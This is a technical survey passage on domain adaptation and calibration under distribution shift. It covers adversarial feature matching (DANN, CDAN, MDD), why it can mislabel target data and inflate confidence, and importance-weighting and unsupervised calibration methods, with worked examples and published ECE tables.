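Settings such as λ are hard to choose without target labels. For their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They trained a network, used it to label the target inputs, and then trained a second network on those inputs with the predicted labels. They scored the settings by the second network's error on held-out labeled source data. This procedure favors settings that preserve class distinctions in both directions, but it doesn't check confidence.

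The gains in accuracy vary widely. For street-view house numbers, with computer-generated digits as the source, DANN closed almost 80% of the gap between a network trained only on source labels and one trained on target labels. On 12 transfers between categories of Amazon product reviews, it raised average accuracy only from 76.1%, for an otherwise identical network, to 76.3%. The divergence estimate also imperfectly predicts how well transfer works. An earlier method that learns features by reconstructing corrupted inputs improved transfer on the same reviews even though it made the domains easier to tell apart.

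### The variants CDAN and MDD

DANN's discriminator receives only the features, so it can't detect whether the right classes match. It may be completely unable to distinguish the domains when the features of clinic photographs of moles overlap with those of hospital photographs of melanomas. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with CDAN, whose discriminator also receives the class probabilities. CDAN multiplies every feature by every class probability. With the features (1, 2) and the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the discriminator receives (0.9, 1.8, 0.1, 0.2). A confident prediction puts nearly all of the features' weight in the block of numbers for one class, so the discriminator compares the domains class by class. With 256 features and 65 classes, the product has 16,640 entries. When the product would have more than 4,096 entries, CDAN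 uses a smaller random projection instead.

The matching relies on the network's own predictions for target inputs, some of which are wrong, so one version of CDAN gives uncertain predictions less weight. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses the weight 1 + exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the class probabilities. The weight is 2 for a completely certain prediction, even if it is wrong, and about 1.02 for one spread evenly over 65 classes.

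Margin disparity discrepancy (MDD), from *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (2019), replaces the discriminator with a second classifier f′ that competes with the main classifier f. *Implicit Class-Conditioned Domain Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) writes the quantity as

MDD = largest value over f′ of (disagreement of f′ and f on target − disagreement of f′ and f on source).

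The second classifier is trained to agree with f on the source and contradict it on the target. *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives the training objective as finding features and a main classifier that minimize the source error plus MDD. The Ben-David divergence searches over all pairs of classifiers, whereas MDD fixes one of them, which makes the adversarial objective easier to optimize. MDD also measures disagreement by margins, meaning how far one class's score exceeds the others.

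Developers still use these methods. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026), for example, applies DANN and CDAN to sound recordings from different devices.

### How matched features can carry the wrong labels

A feature extractor that gives every input the same features makes the domains indistinguishable, but it also makes the source task impossible, so requiring low source error rules it out. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that even matched features and low source error together do not guarantee low target error.

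In their example, each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have label 1. All other inputs have label 0. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" labels every input in both domains correctly, so the best joint error is zero.

Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs. Both domains then lie evenly between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can beat chance. But source inputs have label 1 in the upper half of this range and target inputs have it in the lower half, so a classifier that is always right on the source is always wrong on the target. The Ben-David bound still holds, but it no longer limits the target error, because the best joint error in the new features has risen from 0 to 100%.

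Another feature extractor could have mapped each target input x to 2 − x. The source error would again be zero and the discriminator would again be at chance, but every target answer would be right. The training objective has the same value in both cases, so it does not favor the correct mapping. If the network gives every answer a confidence near 1, its ECE on the target is near 0 with the correct mapping and near 1 with the other.

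Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, construct a similar case in which the network keeps the wrong part of the input. An equivalent case with photographs has cows always on grass and camels always on sand in the source data, and the reverse in the target data. Suppose each animal appears in half the images in each domain. A feature for the background alone has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly, but it gives the wrong animal on every target image. A feature for the animal does equally well on the training objective and is right in both domains.

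The probability of "cow" given the full photograph is the same in both domains, so this is a covariate shift. Given the background alone, the probability is 1 in one domain and 0 in the other. Johansson and colleagues conclude that covariate shift in the inputs does not imply covariate shift in the features, because the features may discard information that matters more in one domain than in the other. They suggest limiting this loss of information by requiring that the network can approximately reconstruct the input from its features.

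#### Different class frequencies

When class frequencies differ between the two domains, perfectly matching the feature distributions makes some errors unavoidable. Suppose influenza affects 5% of source patients and 30% of target patients, as in the earlier example. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the model must diagnose influenza at the same rate in both. That rate can't equal both 5% and 30%, so the source and target error rates add up to at least 25 percentage points, and a model with no source errors is wrong about at least 25% of target patients.

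Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers partly matched features:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (label distance − feature distance)².

Both distances are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and the result applies when the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. With perfect matching in the influenza example, it guarantees a combined error of at least about 4 percentage points, much less than the simple count above. In the authors' one-dimensional example, the combined error is 100%, but the bound is 0 because the classes are equally common in both domains. They acknowledge that the bound is loose. In practice, it means that better matching can force more errors when class frequencies differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label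 Shift* (2020) therefore calls algorithms that combine invariant features with low source error "fundamentally flawed" in that situation.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on four transfers between digit datasets with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. A developer without target labels would not see the decline. The decline fits the theory, although these runs changed the style of the digits as well as their frequencies.

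#### Coverage instead of matching

Johansson and colleagues argue that matching is often stricter than necessary, because under covariate shift the source data only have to cover the target inputs, not match their frequencies. They propose penalizing a difference only where target inputs are common and source inputs are rare.

They tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The source contained all ten digits, and the target was the same collection with more and more digits removed. Training on source labels alone should work well here, since the target contains nothing new. DANN got steadily worse as they removed digits. When the target digits also had photographs as backgrounds, DANN helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than a network trained only on the source.

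Matching the feature distributions does damage when the target lacks some of the source's classes. If the target has no 0s, 1s or 2s, about 30% of source images have features that no target image should have. A discriminator can recognize these features as coming from the source, so the feature extractor learns to give them to target images of other digits. If the matching were perfect and the network made no errors on source images, it would classify about 30% of target images as a 0, 1 or 2, and all of those answers would be wrong.

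Johansson and colleagues then froze DANN's features and trained a new label predictor on them with target labels. The new predictor did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target data. The features had kept the information needed to tell the digits apart, so DANN's errors came from matching those features to the wrong labels.

### Accuracy and calibration error after adaptation

None of these studies measured calibration. In 2020, Wang and colleagues measured it for several adaptation methods on Office-Home, a dataset of pictures of everyday objects in 65 categories. The pictures come in four styles (art, clip art, product images and real-world photographs), which gives 12 transfers from one style to another. All the networks started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet.

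Wang and colleagues found that the adapted networks were more accurate on the target than a network trained only on the source, but had a higher ECE. The pattern was the same on Office-31, a smaller dataset of office objects, and in a transfer from ImageNet photographs to sketches. They plot the comparisons with the unadapted network and tabulate the ECE of three adapted models: CDAN, MDD and MCD (which has two classifiers that must agree across domains). The table below lists these ECE values before any recalibration and the available accuracies for CDAN.

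| Transfer | CDAN accuracy | CDAN ECE | CDAN accuracy + ECE | MCD ECE | MDD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art → clip art | 0.494 | 0.402 | 0.896 | 0.394 | 0.336 |
| Art → product | 0.684 | 0.264 | 0.948 | 0.288 | 0.187 |
| Art → real world | 0.755 | 0.178 | 0.933 | 0.205 | 0.130 |
| Clip art → art | 0.576 | 0.358 | 0.934 | 0.339 | 0.289 |
| Clip art → product | 0.701 | 0.235 | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.229 |
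| Clip art → real world | 0.704 | 0.219 | 0.923 | 0.201 | 0.190 |
| Product → art | – | 0.342 | – | 0.357 | 0.264 |
| Product → clip art | – | 0.421 | – | 0.372 | 0.339 |
| Product → real world | – | 0.177 | – | 0.184 | 0.146 |
| Real world → art | 0.689 | 0.248 | 0.937 | 0.261 | 0.196 |
| Real world → clip art | 0.544 | 0.364 | 0.908 | 0.390 | 0.325 |
| Real world → product | 0.807 | 0.145 | 0.952 | 0.181 | 0.133 |
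| Average of 12 | – | 0.279 | – | 0.288 | 0.230 |

In the transfer from art to clip art, CDAN was right about half the time, and its confidence was off by 40 percentage points on average. The problem also affects text. Adapted classifiers of product reviews had an average ECE of 0.167 over 12 transfers.

Accuracy and ECE rose together only in the comparison between adapted and unadapted networks. Wang and colleagues rank MDD as the most accurate of the methods they compared, and it has the lowest average ECE of the three in the table. For CDAN, the transfers with the highest accuracy also have the lowest ECE.

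### Why adaptation raises confidence

The domain-adversarial objective contains no term for calibration on the target. The label loss rewards good probabilities only on source examples, and the domain loss doesn't depend on whether any answer is correct. The missing term explains why training doesn't prevent overconfidence on the target, but it can't explain why adaptation makes calibration worse, because the objective of an unadapted network lacks it too.

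Feature matching itself better explains the high confidence on target inputs. The label predictor computes confidence from the features alone, so if source and target features have the same distribution, the confidences do too. Source confidence is usually high because the network has trained on source labels. The network is then just as confident on target inputs, on average, whether or not it has matched them to the right classes.

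Adaptation can raise accuracy and ECE together. Suppose an unadapted network is right on 45% of target images with an average confidence of 65%, and adaptation raises its accuracy to 55% and its average confidence to 90%. If the network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE grows from 0.20 to 0.35. Images matched to the wrong class harm calibration the most, because the network may have been unsure about them before and now gives wrong answers with high confidence.

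The CDAN results in the table fit this account. ECE is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE, and equals that sum if the network is overconfident in every bin. Across the nine transfers, accuracy varies from 49% to 81%, but the sum stays between 90% and 95%. CDAN's average confidence on the target thus seems to have been nearly the same regardless of its accuracy. This doesn't prove that adaptation caused the high confidence, since an unadapted network might show a similar pattern at a lower level. A direct test would compare the same network's confidence in its wrong answers with and without adaptation.

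Some methods may further increase confidence on target inputs. In CDAN, the discriminator receives the class probabilities, and both the features and the classifier are trained to make the domains harder for it to distinguish. If predictions are confident on the source and uncertain on the target, the discriminator can tell the domains apart by that difference alone, so training favors confident predictions on the target too. MDD trains the features so that a competing classifier can't easily disagree with the main one on target inputs. This tends to move those inputs away from the boundaries between classes, where confidence is low.

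But this pattern doesn't seem to require an adversary. Wang and colleagues also saw it with DAN and JAN, which have no discriminator and match statistics of the source and target features directly. This suggests that feature matching is the common cause, although their experiments did not isolate it.

Hekler and colleagues found that some networks newer than ResNet-50 are underconfident on familiar data, so the size of the effect may differ for them. If matching transfers the source's confidence to the target, it would also transfer underconfidence, which could offset some of the overconfidence there. The 2020 measurements aren't enough to determine whether this happens in current vision models, and they are even weaker evidence about large language models.

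Fitting the temperature to the true target labels (the oracle temperature) reduced the average ECE over the 12 transfers to about 0.06 for each of the three methods. A single temperature per model therefore removed most of the error, and the remaining difficulty is finding it without target labels. Adaptation can also help with this, because a calibration method can use the aligned features to find the labeled source examples that most resemble the target.

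## Reweighting labeled source data to resemble the test data

Importance weighting calibrates a model on labeled source data, giving more weight to examples that resemble the target inputs and less to examples that would rarely occur among them. The developer needs held-out labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs. Under covariate shift with overlapping inputs, the correction is exact if the developer knows the right weights. In practice the developer has to estimate them, and estimation errors often cancel the benefit.

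### From a target average to a weighted source average

Let ℓ(x, y) be any loss for an input x with label y, such as the NLL at some temperature. Its average over the target distribution q is

E_q[ℓ] = Σ q(x) q(y|x) ℓ(x, y),

where the sum runs over all inputs and labels. Two steps turn this into an average over the source distribution p.

1. Replace q(y|x) with p(y|x). Covariate shift makes the two equal.
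2. Multiply and divide each term by p(x). This works only if p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is.

With w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the result is

E_q[ℓ] = Σ p(x) p(y|x) w(x) ℓ(x, y) = E_p[w(x) ℓ(x, y)].

The right-hand side needs only source labels. The developer multiplies the loss of each held-out source example by its weight, averages the products, and picks the temperature with the lowest average.

A domain discriminator can supply the weights. If it trains on equal numbers of source and target inputs, its ideal output for an input x is the probability

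g(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

that x came from the source. Solving for the ratio gives

w(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x).

If the numbers of source and target inputs differ, the developer also multiplies each weight by the number of source inputs divided by the number of target inputs. The discriminator itself needs calibration, because its probabilities have to be accurate, not just its guesses. This calibration is easy because the developer knows which domain every input came from.

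Suppose that a developer has 100 labeled source examples, 90 easy and 10 hard, and that only 30% of the target inputs are easy.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Source examples | 90 | 10 |
| Share of target inputs | 30% | 70% |
| Ideal discriminator output | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Weight per example | 1/3 | 7 |
| Total weight | 30 | 70 |
| Model's accuracy | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The unweighted accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915. The weighted accuracy is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705, which is what the model would achieve on the target. If there are two classes and the model's confidence is always 0.95, the best temperature rises from 1.24 without weights to 3.38 with them.

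The price is a less precise estimate, because ten examples now carry 70% of the weight. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give roughly the same precision:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / (90 × 1/9 + 10 × 49) = 20.

The developer has 100 labels, but the estimated accuracy is only as precise as it would be with about 20. Its standard error is about 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for the unweighted accuracy.

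For large samples, the effective sample size is close to the number of examples divided by E_p[w²], the average squared weight, which is 5 here. The same quantity limits the variance of the weighted loss. For losses between 0 and 1,

variance of w × ℓ ≤ E_p[w²] − (average target loss)².

This is the simplest case of a bound that Wang and colleagues use to explain why weighting becomes unreliable when source and target are far apart. Pampari and Ermon (2020) use the same bound for this purpose in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*. The average squared weight is 1 when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

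### A bound on the target calibration error

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, derived a bound on calibration error that includes the error in the estimated weights. They measure calibration error as the average squared distance between the model's probabilities and the corresponding true frequencies. Later papers call their method CPCS. The proof has four steps, where ŵ is the estimated weight.

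1. The Brier score equals this calibration error plus a term that is never negative. The target calibration error is therefore at most the target Brier score.
2. By the identity above, the target Brier score is E_p[w × Brier], which equals E_p[ŵ × Brier] + E_p[(w − ŵ) × Brier].
3. The second of these two terms is at most ½ E_p[Brier] + ½ E_p[(w − ŵ)²], by two standard inequalities.
4. If no weight exceeds U, the average squared error of the weights is at most 2(1 + U)⁴ times the discriminator's excess error. The excess error is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible discriminator.

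Together these give

target calibration error ≤ E_p[(ŵ + ½) × Brier] + (1 + U)⁴ × (excess error of the discriminator).

Step 3 uses 1 as the upper bound on the Brier score. With several classes the score can reach 2, which changes a constant but not the argument.

The bound shows what to optimize, but it is far too loose to certify that a model is well calibrated. In the worked example, U is 7, so (1 + U)⁴ is 4,096. An excess error of 0.001 would add about 4.1 to the bound, which is more than the largest possible calibration error.

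The added ½ gives every source example some weight regardless of how closely it resembles the target, which pulls the result back toward ordinary calibration. In the example, each of the 90 easy examples would get a weight of 0.83 and each of the ten hard examples 7.5, so the hard examples would carry 50% of the total weight instead of the correct 70%.

Park and colleagues minimize the two parts of the bound separately.

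1. Run the trained classifier on source and target inputs, and store the features from its second-to-last layer.
2. Train a discriminator on these features and calibrate it with temperature scaling.
3. Convert the discriminator's outputs for held-out source examples into weights.
4. Fit the classifier's temperature by minimizing the weighted Brier score on those examples.

The full algorithm adds adversarial feature learning because weights computed on the original features may have no reasonable upper limit. Extra layers on top of the classifier learn features that make the domains hard to tell apart. The developer then freezes these layers, trains a new discriminator on their output, and uses that discriminator to compute the weights. A new label predictor trained on the aligned features provides the confidence. In the experiments, the original classifier still chooses the answer, and the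 new predictor estimates the probability that this answer is right.

### Where weighting helps and where it fails

Park and colleagues tested both versions on images of digits and office objects. USPS, like MNIST, contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. The office images come from Amazon's website, a webcam and a DSLR camera. The table gives the classifier's error rate on the target and the average ECE over ten runs.

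| Transfer | Error rate | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Weighting alone | Weighting and aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 47% | 0.424 | 0.369 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| MNIST → USPS | 23% | 0.213 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 34% | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 70% | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.255 | 0.086 |
| Amazon → webcam | 62% | 0.438 | 0.267 | 0.218 | – |
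| DSLR → Amazon | 70% | 0.351 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.213 |
| Webcam → Amazon | 58% | 0.275 | 0.546 | 0.542 | – |

Weighting alone worked very well when the source was USPS and the target was MNIST. Park and colleagues think this is because MNIST resembles USPS but varies more, so USPS contains some examples of the kinds of images that are common in MNIST.

From MNIST to SVHN, weighting alone raised the ECE from 0.103 to 0.255, with a standard deviation of 0.090 across runs that differed only in the random choices made during training. Few handwritten digits look like photographed house numbers, so most weights were close to zero and the temperature depended on a handful of examples. From MNIST to USPS, the weights of individual examples varied even more between runs, but many examples had substantial weight, so the errors partly averaged out.

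For a network trained on webcam pictures and tested on Amazon pictures, weighting changed almost nothing, and weighted and ordinary temperature scaling both gave worse calibration than no scaling. The network was right on 42% of the Amazon pictures, but ordinary temperature scaling raised its average confidence on them from about 0.69 to 0.97. Such a temperature makes sense if the network was right on nearly all of the 119 held-out webcam pictures. In that case no weights could have helped, because weighting can only emphasize source examples that the network already gets wrong, and a weighted average of outcomes that are almost all correct is still close to 100%.

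Aligned features brought large gains in the two transfers to Amazon pictures, and weighting contributed little. From DSLR to Amazon, the ECE was 0.214 with aligned features alone and 0.213 with weights added.

### The same method with the true weights

Pampari and Ermon developed a similar method the same year. It applies the weights to the loss that an existing calibration method minimizes, such as the NLL for temperature scaling. Pampari and Ermon also tested the method with exactly correct weights.

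Pampari and Ermon built two-class problems from CIFAR-10 images and mixed the classes in different proportions in the source and the target. In one problem, the proportions were 5:1 in the source and 1:3 in the target. Temperature scaling on the source left an ECE of 0.144 on the target. Using the true weights reduced it to 0.030, close to the 0.029 reached with target labels. Adding random noise to the true weights made the results worse, and with enough noise the network would have been better calibrated without any correction. Weighting could also do worse than ordinary temperature scaling when the validation set was very small.

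They describe these problems as covariate shift, but changing the class proportions produces a label shift, which is also a covariate shift only if each image determines its class with certainty. The true weights also came from the class labels, which a discriminator does not receive. The experiment therefore shows that correct weights are enough for good calibration, but not that a developer could find them.

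The benefit was much smaller with estimated weights. On the 12 transfers of Office-Home, using networks adapted with CDAN, temperature scaling had an average ECE of 0.098 with weighting and 0.096 without it. Weighting lowered the ECE in six transfers and raised it in the other six. It helped Platt scaling more, reducing the average ECE from 0.134 to 0.088, compared with 0.103 for the uncalibrated networks. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the network's outputs, so it has many more parameters that can be misestimated.

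### Limiting the influence of large weights

A few very large weights can dominate the estimate, and the usual remedy is to clip every weight above some limit. Wang and colleagues argue that the right limit differs from task to task and is hard to choose in advance. Instead, their method, TransCal, raises each estimated weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and λ = 0 makes them all equal to 1, which gives ordinary calibration on the source data.

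In the worked example, setting the exponent λ to 0.5 changes the weights from 1/3 and 7 to 0.58 and 2.65. The effective sample size rises from 20 to about 61, but the estimated accuracy, after dividing by the total weight, rises from the correct 0.705 to 0.83. The exponent thus reduces random error but biases the estimate toward the accuracy on the source data.

Wang and colleagues present the exponent λ as a way to reduce bias. It can do that if the discriminator exaggerates the weights, but it adds bias if the weights were already right. TransCal chooses λ and the temperature together by minimizing the estimated calibration error. This objective doesn't measure whether the weights are accurate, so minimizing it may select a λ that makes the network look well calibrated over one that makes the weighted source data resemble the target data.

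TransCal minimizes a weighted ECE. The weighting identity applies to the size, accuracy and confidence of each bin, from which one can compute the ECE. It does not apply to the ECE directly, because ECE is not an average of losses on individual examples.

#### Control variates

TransCal reduces random error with control variates, a standard technique from simulation. Suppose u is a noisy estimate and t is a second quantity, computed from the same sample, whose true mean τ is known. If t happens to come out too high and usually does so together with u, then u is probably too high as well. The corrected estimate is

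u* = u − (Cov(u, t) / Var(t)) × (t − τ).

Its variance is (1 − ρ²) times the variance of u, where ρ is the correlation between u and t. With a correlation of 0.8, for example, the correction removes 64% of the variance.

TransCal makes two such corrections in sequence. The first uses the weights, whose true mean is 1. If a source sample in the worked example contained 12 hard examples instead of 10, the average weight would be 1.13, a sign that the sample has too many hard examples. The second uses the source accuracy, whose mean should equal the average source confidence if the model is calibrated on the source data.

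Both known means are approximations. The exponent lowers the average weight, to 0.78 in the example with λ = 0.5, so the first correction partly offsets a deviation that the exponent caused. The second mean relies on the network being calibrated on the source data, which may not be true of a network that needs recalibration.

The control variates nevertheless contributed most of the gain in Wang and colleagues' experiments with CDAN on nine Office-Home transfers. TransCal's average ECE was 0.135. Removing the exponent raised it to 0.145, and removing the control variates raised it to 0.186, which is worse than the 0.168 of ordinary temperature scaling. On the Amazon reviews, TransCal reached 0.059, compared with 0.092 for temperature scaling and 0.022 for the oracle temperature.

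#### Later tests of the same methods

Two later studies repeated the comparison on Office-Home with other adapted networks. Joo and Klabjan (2023), in *IW-GAE*, used MDD. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, ran the TransCal developers' code on several kinds of network, including CDAN+E, the version of CDAN that gives uncertain predictions less weight. The table lists the average ECE alongside the original CDAN results.

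| Networks | Transfers | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | CPCS | TransCal | Oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAN | 9 | 0.268 | 0.168 | 0.198 | 0.135 | 0.062 |
| MDD | 12 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.084 |
| CDAN+E | 9 | 0.313 | 0.168 | 0.245 | 0.221 | 0.054 |

Each of the three methods that use no target labels is best in one row, and temperature scaling is best in the last row by a wide margin. In every row, even the best method left an ECE more than twice as high as the oracle temperature would have.

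The contradictory results for TransCal come largely from the choice of transfers. The original comparison leaves out the three transfers from product images, and Penso and Goldberger leave out the three from real-world photographs. On the six transfers that both include, TransCal averages 0.132 against 0.164 for temperature scaling in the original study, and 0.163 against 0.142 in the later one, so the differences are modest and in opposite directions. On the three transfers from product images, TransCal averages 0.336, about the same as no calibration. Its temperatures there were between 0.95 and 1.03, whereas the oracle temperatures were between 2.2 and 3.5.

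TransCal did even worse on DomainNet, a larger dataset with 345 categories. Joo and Klabjan measured an average ECE of 0.254 with TransCal, compared with 0.101 for uncalibrated networks and 0.092 for temperature scaling. Penso and Goldberger also found that TransCal worsened the networks' calibration on DomainNet.

CPCS can adjust confidence in the wrong direction. In Penso and Goldberger's transfer from art to clip art, it set the temperature to 0.57, which raises confidence, although the network was already badly overconfident and the oracle temperature was 3.61. Unweighted source data gave 2.02. A temperature as low as 0.57 would result if most of the weight fell on a few source images that the network happened to classify correctly.

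### Estimating the accuracy of groups

Joo and Klabjan's method, IW-GAE, sorts the inputs into ten groups by the network's original confidence and uses importance weights to estimate the target accuracy of each group. Every target input in a group then gets that estimate as its new confidence, instead of a confidence rescaled by a fitted temperature.

Exact weights for individual images are hard to estimate, so IW-GAE estimates ranges instead. It sorts the images into ten bins using rough weights from a discriminator, then computes a confidence interval for each bin's average weight from the number of source and target images in the bin. It then looks for the combination of weights within these intervals that makes two estimates of each group's source accuracy agree.

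The direct estimate is the share of the group's labeled source examples that the network gets right. The indirect estimate first uses the weights to predict the group's target accuracy from the source labels. It then uses the inverse weights to translate that prediction back to the source, assuming that all target inputs in the group have the same accuracy:

indirect estimate = (average of 1/w over target inputs in the group) × (average of w × correctness over source examples in the group),

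where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the weights distort the group's accuracy, the round trip is likely to end at a different number from the direct estimate. Further constraints keep the average weight in each group close to the ratio between the group's share of the target and its share of the source. The method repeats the search for six temperatures between 0.85 and 1.10, which affect only how it assigns target inputs to groups, and keeps the temperature with the best agreement.

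The two estimates can agree at more than one predicted target accuracy. Take a group that is equally common in both domains and has a source accuracy of 0.9. The estimates agree perfectly whether its weights are all 1 or all 0.8, because the factors 0.8 and 1/0.8 cancel, but the predicted target accuracy is 0.9 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. The published tolerances allow both solutions, so only the confidence intervals for the weights can rule one of them out. Joo and Klabjan do prove an upper limit on the error, which includes a term for differences in accuracy within a group, but they acknowledge that the limit may be loose.

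Their case for the method is therefore mainly empirical. Across 720 sets of weights on Office-Home, the error in the estimated source accuracy correlated at 0.8 with the error in the estimated target accuracy. With the MDD networks from the table above, IW-GAE had an average ECE of 0.089, close to the oracle temperature's 0.084. It did better than the oracle on some transfers, such as art to product images (0.047 against 0.107). It can do so because it sets each group's confidence separately, whereas the oracle uses one temperature for all inputs. Choosing the midpoint of each interval instead of searching for agreement gave an average ECE of 0.192.

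The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On DomainNet, IW-GAE reached 0.063, compared with 0.030 for the oracle temperature. In a transfer from computer-generated to real images, the figures were 0.147 and 0.055. With CDAN and MCD on Office-Home, IW-GAE improved on the best competing method by only 2% and 5%. Joo and Klabjan also tested two pretrained language models, XLM-R and GPT-2, and found that none of the weighting methods improved on standard calibration. They suspect that the models' huge training sets already included text like the target's, which would leave little shift to correct. Both models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

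### Aligned features leave little to weight

Weighting works best when the source and target data overlap but differ in how often each kind of input occurs. Neural network features seldom meet this condition, and adversarial training changes the features in a way that replaces one problem with another.

On unaligned features, a discriminator can often separate the two domains almost perfectly. Suppose it gives 990 of 1,000 source examples a 99.9% probability of coming from the source and the other ten a 1% probability. The weights are then 0.001 and 99, and the effective sample size is ten. The large weights matter a lot and are hard to estimate accurately, because a change in the discriminator's output from 1% to 2% cuts a weight from 99 to 49. If the separation is perfect, the domains don't overlap and the weights are undefined for the target inputs.

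Aligned features have the opposite problem. If adversarial training aligns the features completely, the discriminator gives every input a 50% probability of coming from the source, so all the weights equal 1 and the method reduces to ordinary calibration on the source. Pampari and Ermon recommend aligned features because they lower the variance and increase the overlap. They note that alignment never entirely removes the difference between the domains in practice, and the weights correct for the difference that remains.

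Alignment can also invalidate the assumption behind the weights, which is that the probability of each label given the discriminator's input is the same in both domains. Johansson and colleagues showed that learned features can violate this assumption even when the full inputs satisfy it. Weights computed from such features would be correct density ratios but still give the wrong accuracy estimate.

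A developer can partly check for these problems without labels. A small effective sample size is a sign that a few examples determine the temperature, and refitting the discriminator with different random choices shows how stable the weights are. Weights that are all close to 1 are harder to interpret, because they may mean that there is no shift, that the features are aligned, or that the discriminator is too weak to detect the shift.

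### Source images that resemble the target

If weighting works as intended, the source examples with the largest weights should best show how the network performs on the target. Penso and Goldberger checked this for the Office-Home transfer from art to clip art. They weighted the held-out source images as TransCal does, sorted them by weight into five equal groups, and measured the accuracy in each. The accuracy was about the same in all five groups and well above the accuracy on the target. They conclude that weighting rests on a false assumption, because the source images most like the target are no better than the rest for estimating the network's performance on the target.

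The result explains why the fitted temperatures in their experiments were too low. If the network is about equally accurate on every part of the source, reweighting those parts cannot lower the estimated accuracy to the target's level. On the nine transfers with CDAN+E, the average oracle temperature was 2.86, but temperature scaling gave 1.87, TransCal 1.57 and CPCS 1.46.

But the flat accuracies do not prove that covariate shift fails, because bad weights would also produce them. In the worked example, covariate shift holds exactly. If the discriminator ranked the 100 source examples at random, each of the five groups of 20 would contain about 18 easy examples and two hard ones. Each group's accuracy would be about 0.915, far above the target's 0.705. With the right weights, the top group would contain all ten hard examples and ten easy ones, and its accuracy would be 0.775.

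The weights are likely to be bad here for three reasons. Adversarial training has removed much of what distinguishes the domains, so the ranking may reflect mostly noise. The discriminator might also rank images by a property such as line thickness, which separates art from clip art but has little to do with how hard an image is to classify. Finally, TransCal trains its discriminator on source images whose labels the network has already learned, then applies it to held-out images. The discriminator may judge some held-out images to be similar to target images merely because the network has never seen them.

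Better weights might not be enough, either. If the features are aligned so well that no discriminator can tell the domains apart, the correct weights are all 1. If the probability of a right answer given the features were also the same in both domains, the network would be equally accurate in both. It is much less accurate on the target, so that probability must have changed, which violates covariate shift. The less the calibration error is due to wrong weights, the more it must be due to this violation. The nearly constant confidence of the CDAN networks in the previous section suggests such a violation.

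Bad weights and changed label probabilities probably both contribute, in proportions that vary with the network and the transfer. Pampari and Ermon's success with true weights does not rule out changed label probabilities in other transfers, because their experiment guaranteed that the required assumption held. With some target labels, a developer could distinguish the two explanations by comparing the network's accuracy on source and target images that have nearly the same features. Equal accuracy would suggest that the weights were bad, while lower accuracy on the target images would mean that no weights computed from those features could have given the right answer.

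## Estimating accuracy and building stand-in labels on the target data

A developer can also fit the temperature on the unlabeled target inputs. The developer can measure the network's confidence on these inputs directly, but still needs some indication of how often its answers are right. Some methods construct stand-in labels for the inputs, and others estimate the network's overall accuracy on them. Because unlabeled data don't determine accuracy, each method relies on an assumption about where the network makes mistakes.

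### Weighting every possible label

Mozafari, Gomes and Gagné (2019), in *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs*, proposed unsupervised temperature scaling (UTS). It needs a trained model, unlabeled target inputs and the frequency of each class, which it assumes to be the same in the source and the target. UTS counts every input x toward every class k with a weight W_k(x), and chooses the temperature that minimizes

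−Σ_x Σ_k W_k(x) × log(probability of class k at temperature T).

The weight is 1 for the class that the model predicts. For any other class, to which the model gives probability s_k, it is

W_k(x) = (s_k / (1 − s_k))^(1/w).

The first parentheses contain the odds of class k. The number w corrects these odds for overconfidence, much as a temperature does. UTS first fits w so that the total weight of each class is as close as possible to its known frequency, and then fits T.

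Suppose a two-class model always has a confidence of 0.95 but is right only 80% of the time. The other class has odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and w = 2.12 raises its weight to 0.25. The weights 1 and 0.25 are in the correct ratio of 80 to 20, so minimizing the loss gives T = 2.12 and a confidence of 0.8.

But class frequencies are a poor guide to this w, because they add up to 1, while the correct weights add up to 1.25 per input. If the model already predicts each class as often as it occurs, the closest match is a w near zero, which removes the weight of the other class. The loss then counts every answer as correct and keeps falling as the temperature drops. The result may therefore depend on which values of w the developer allows.

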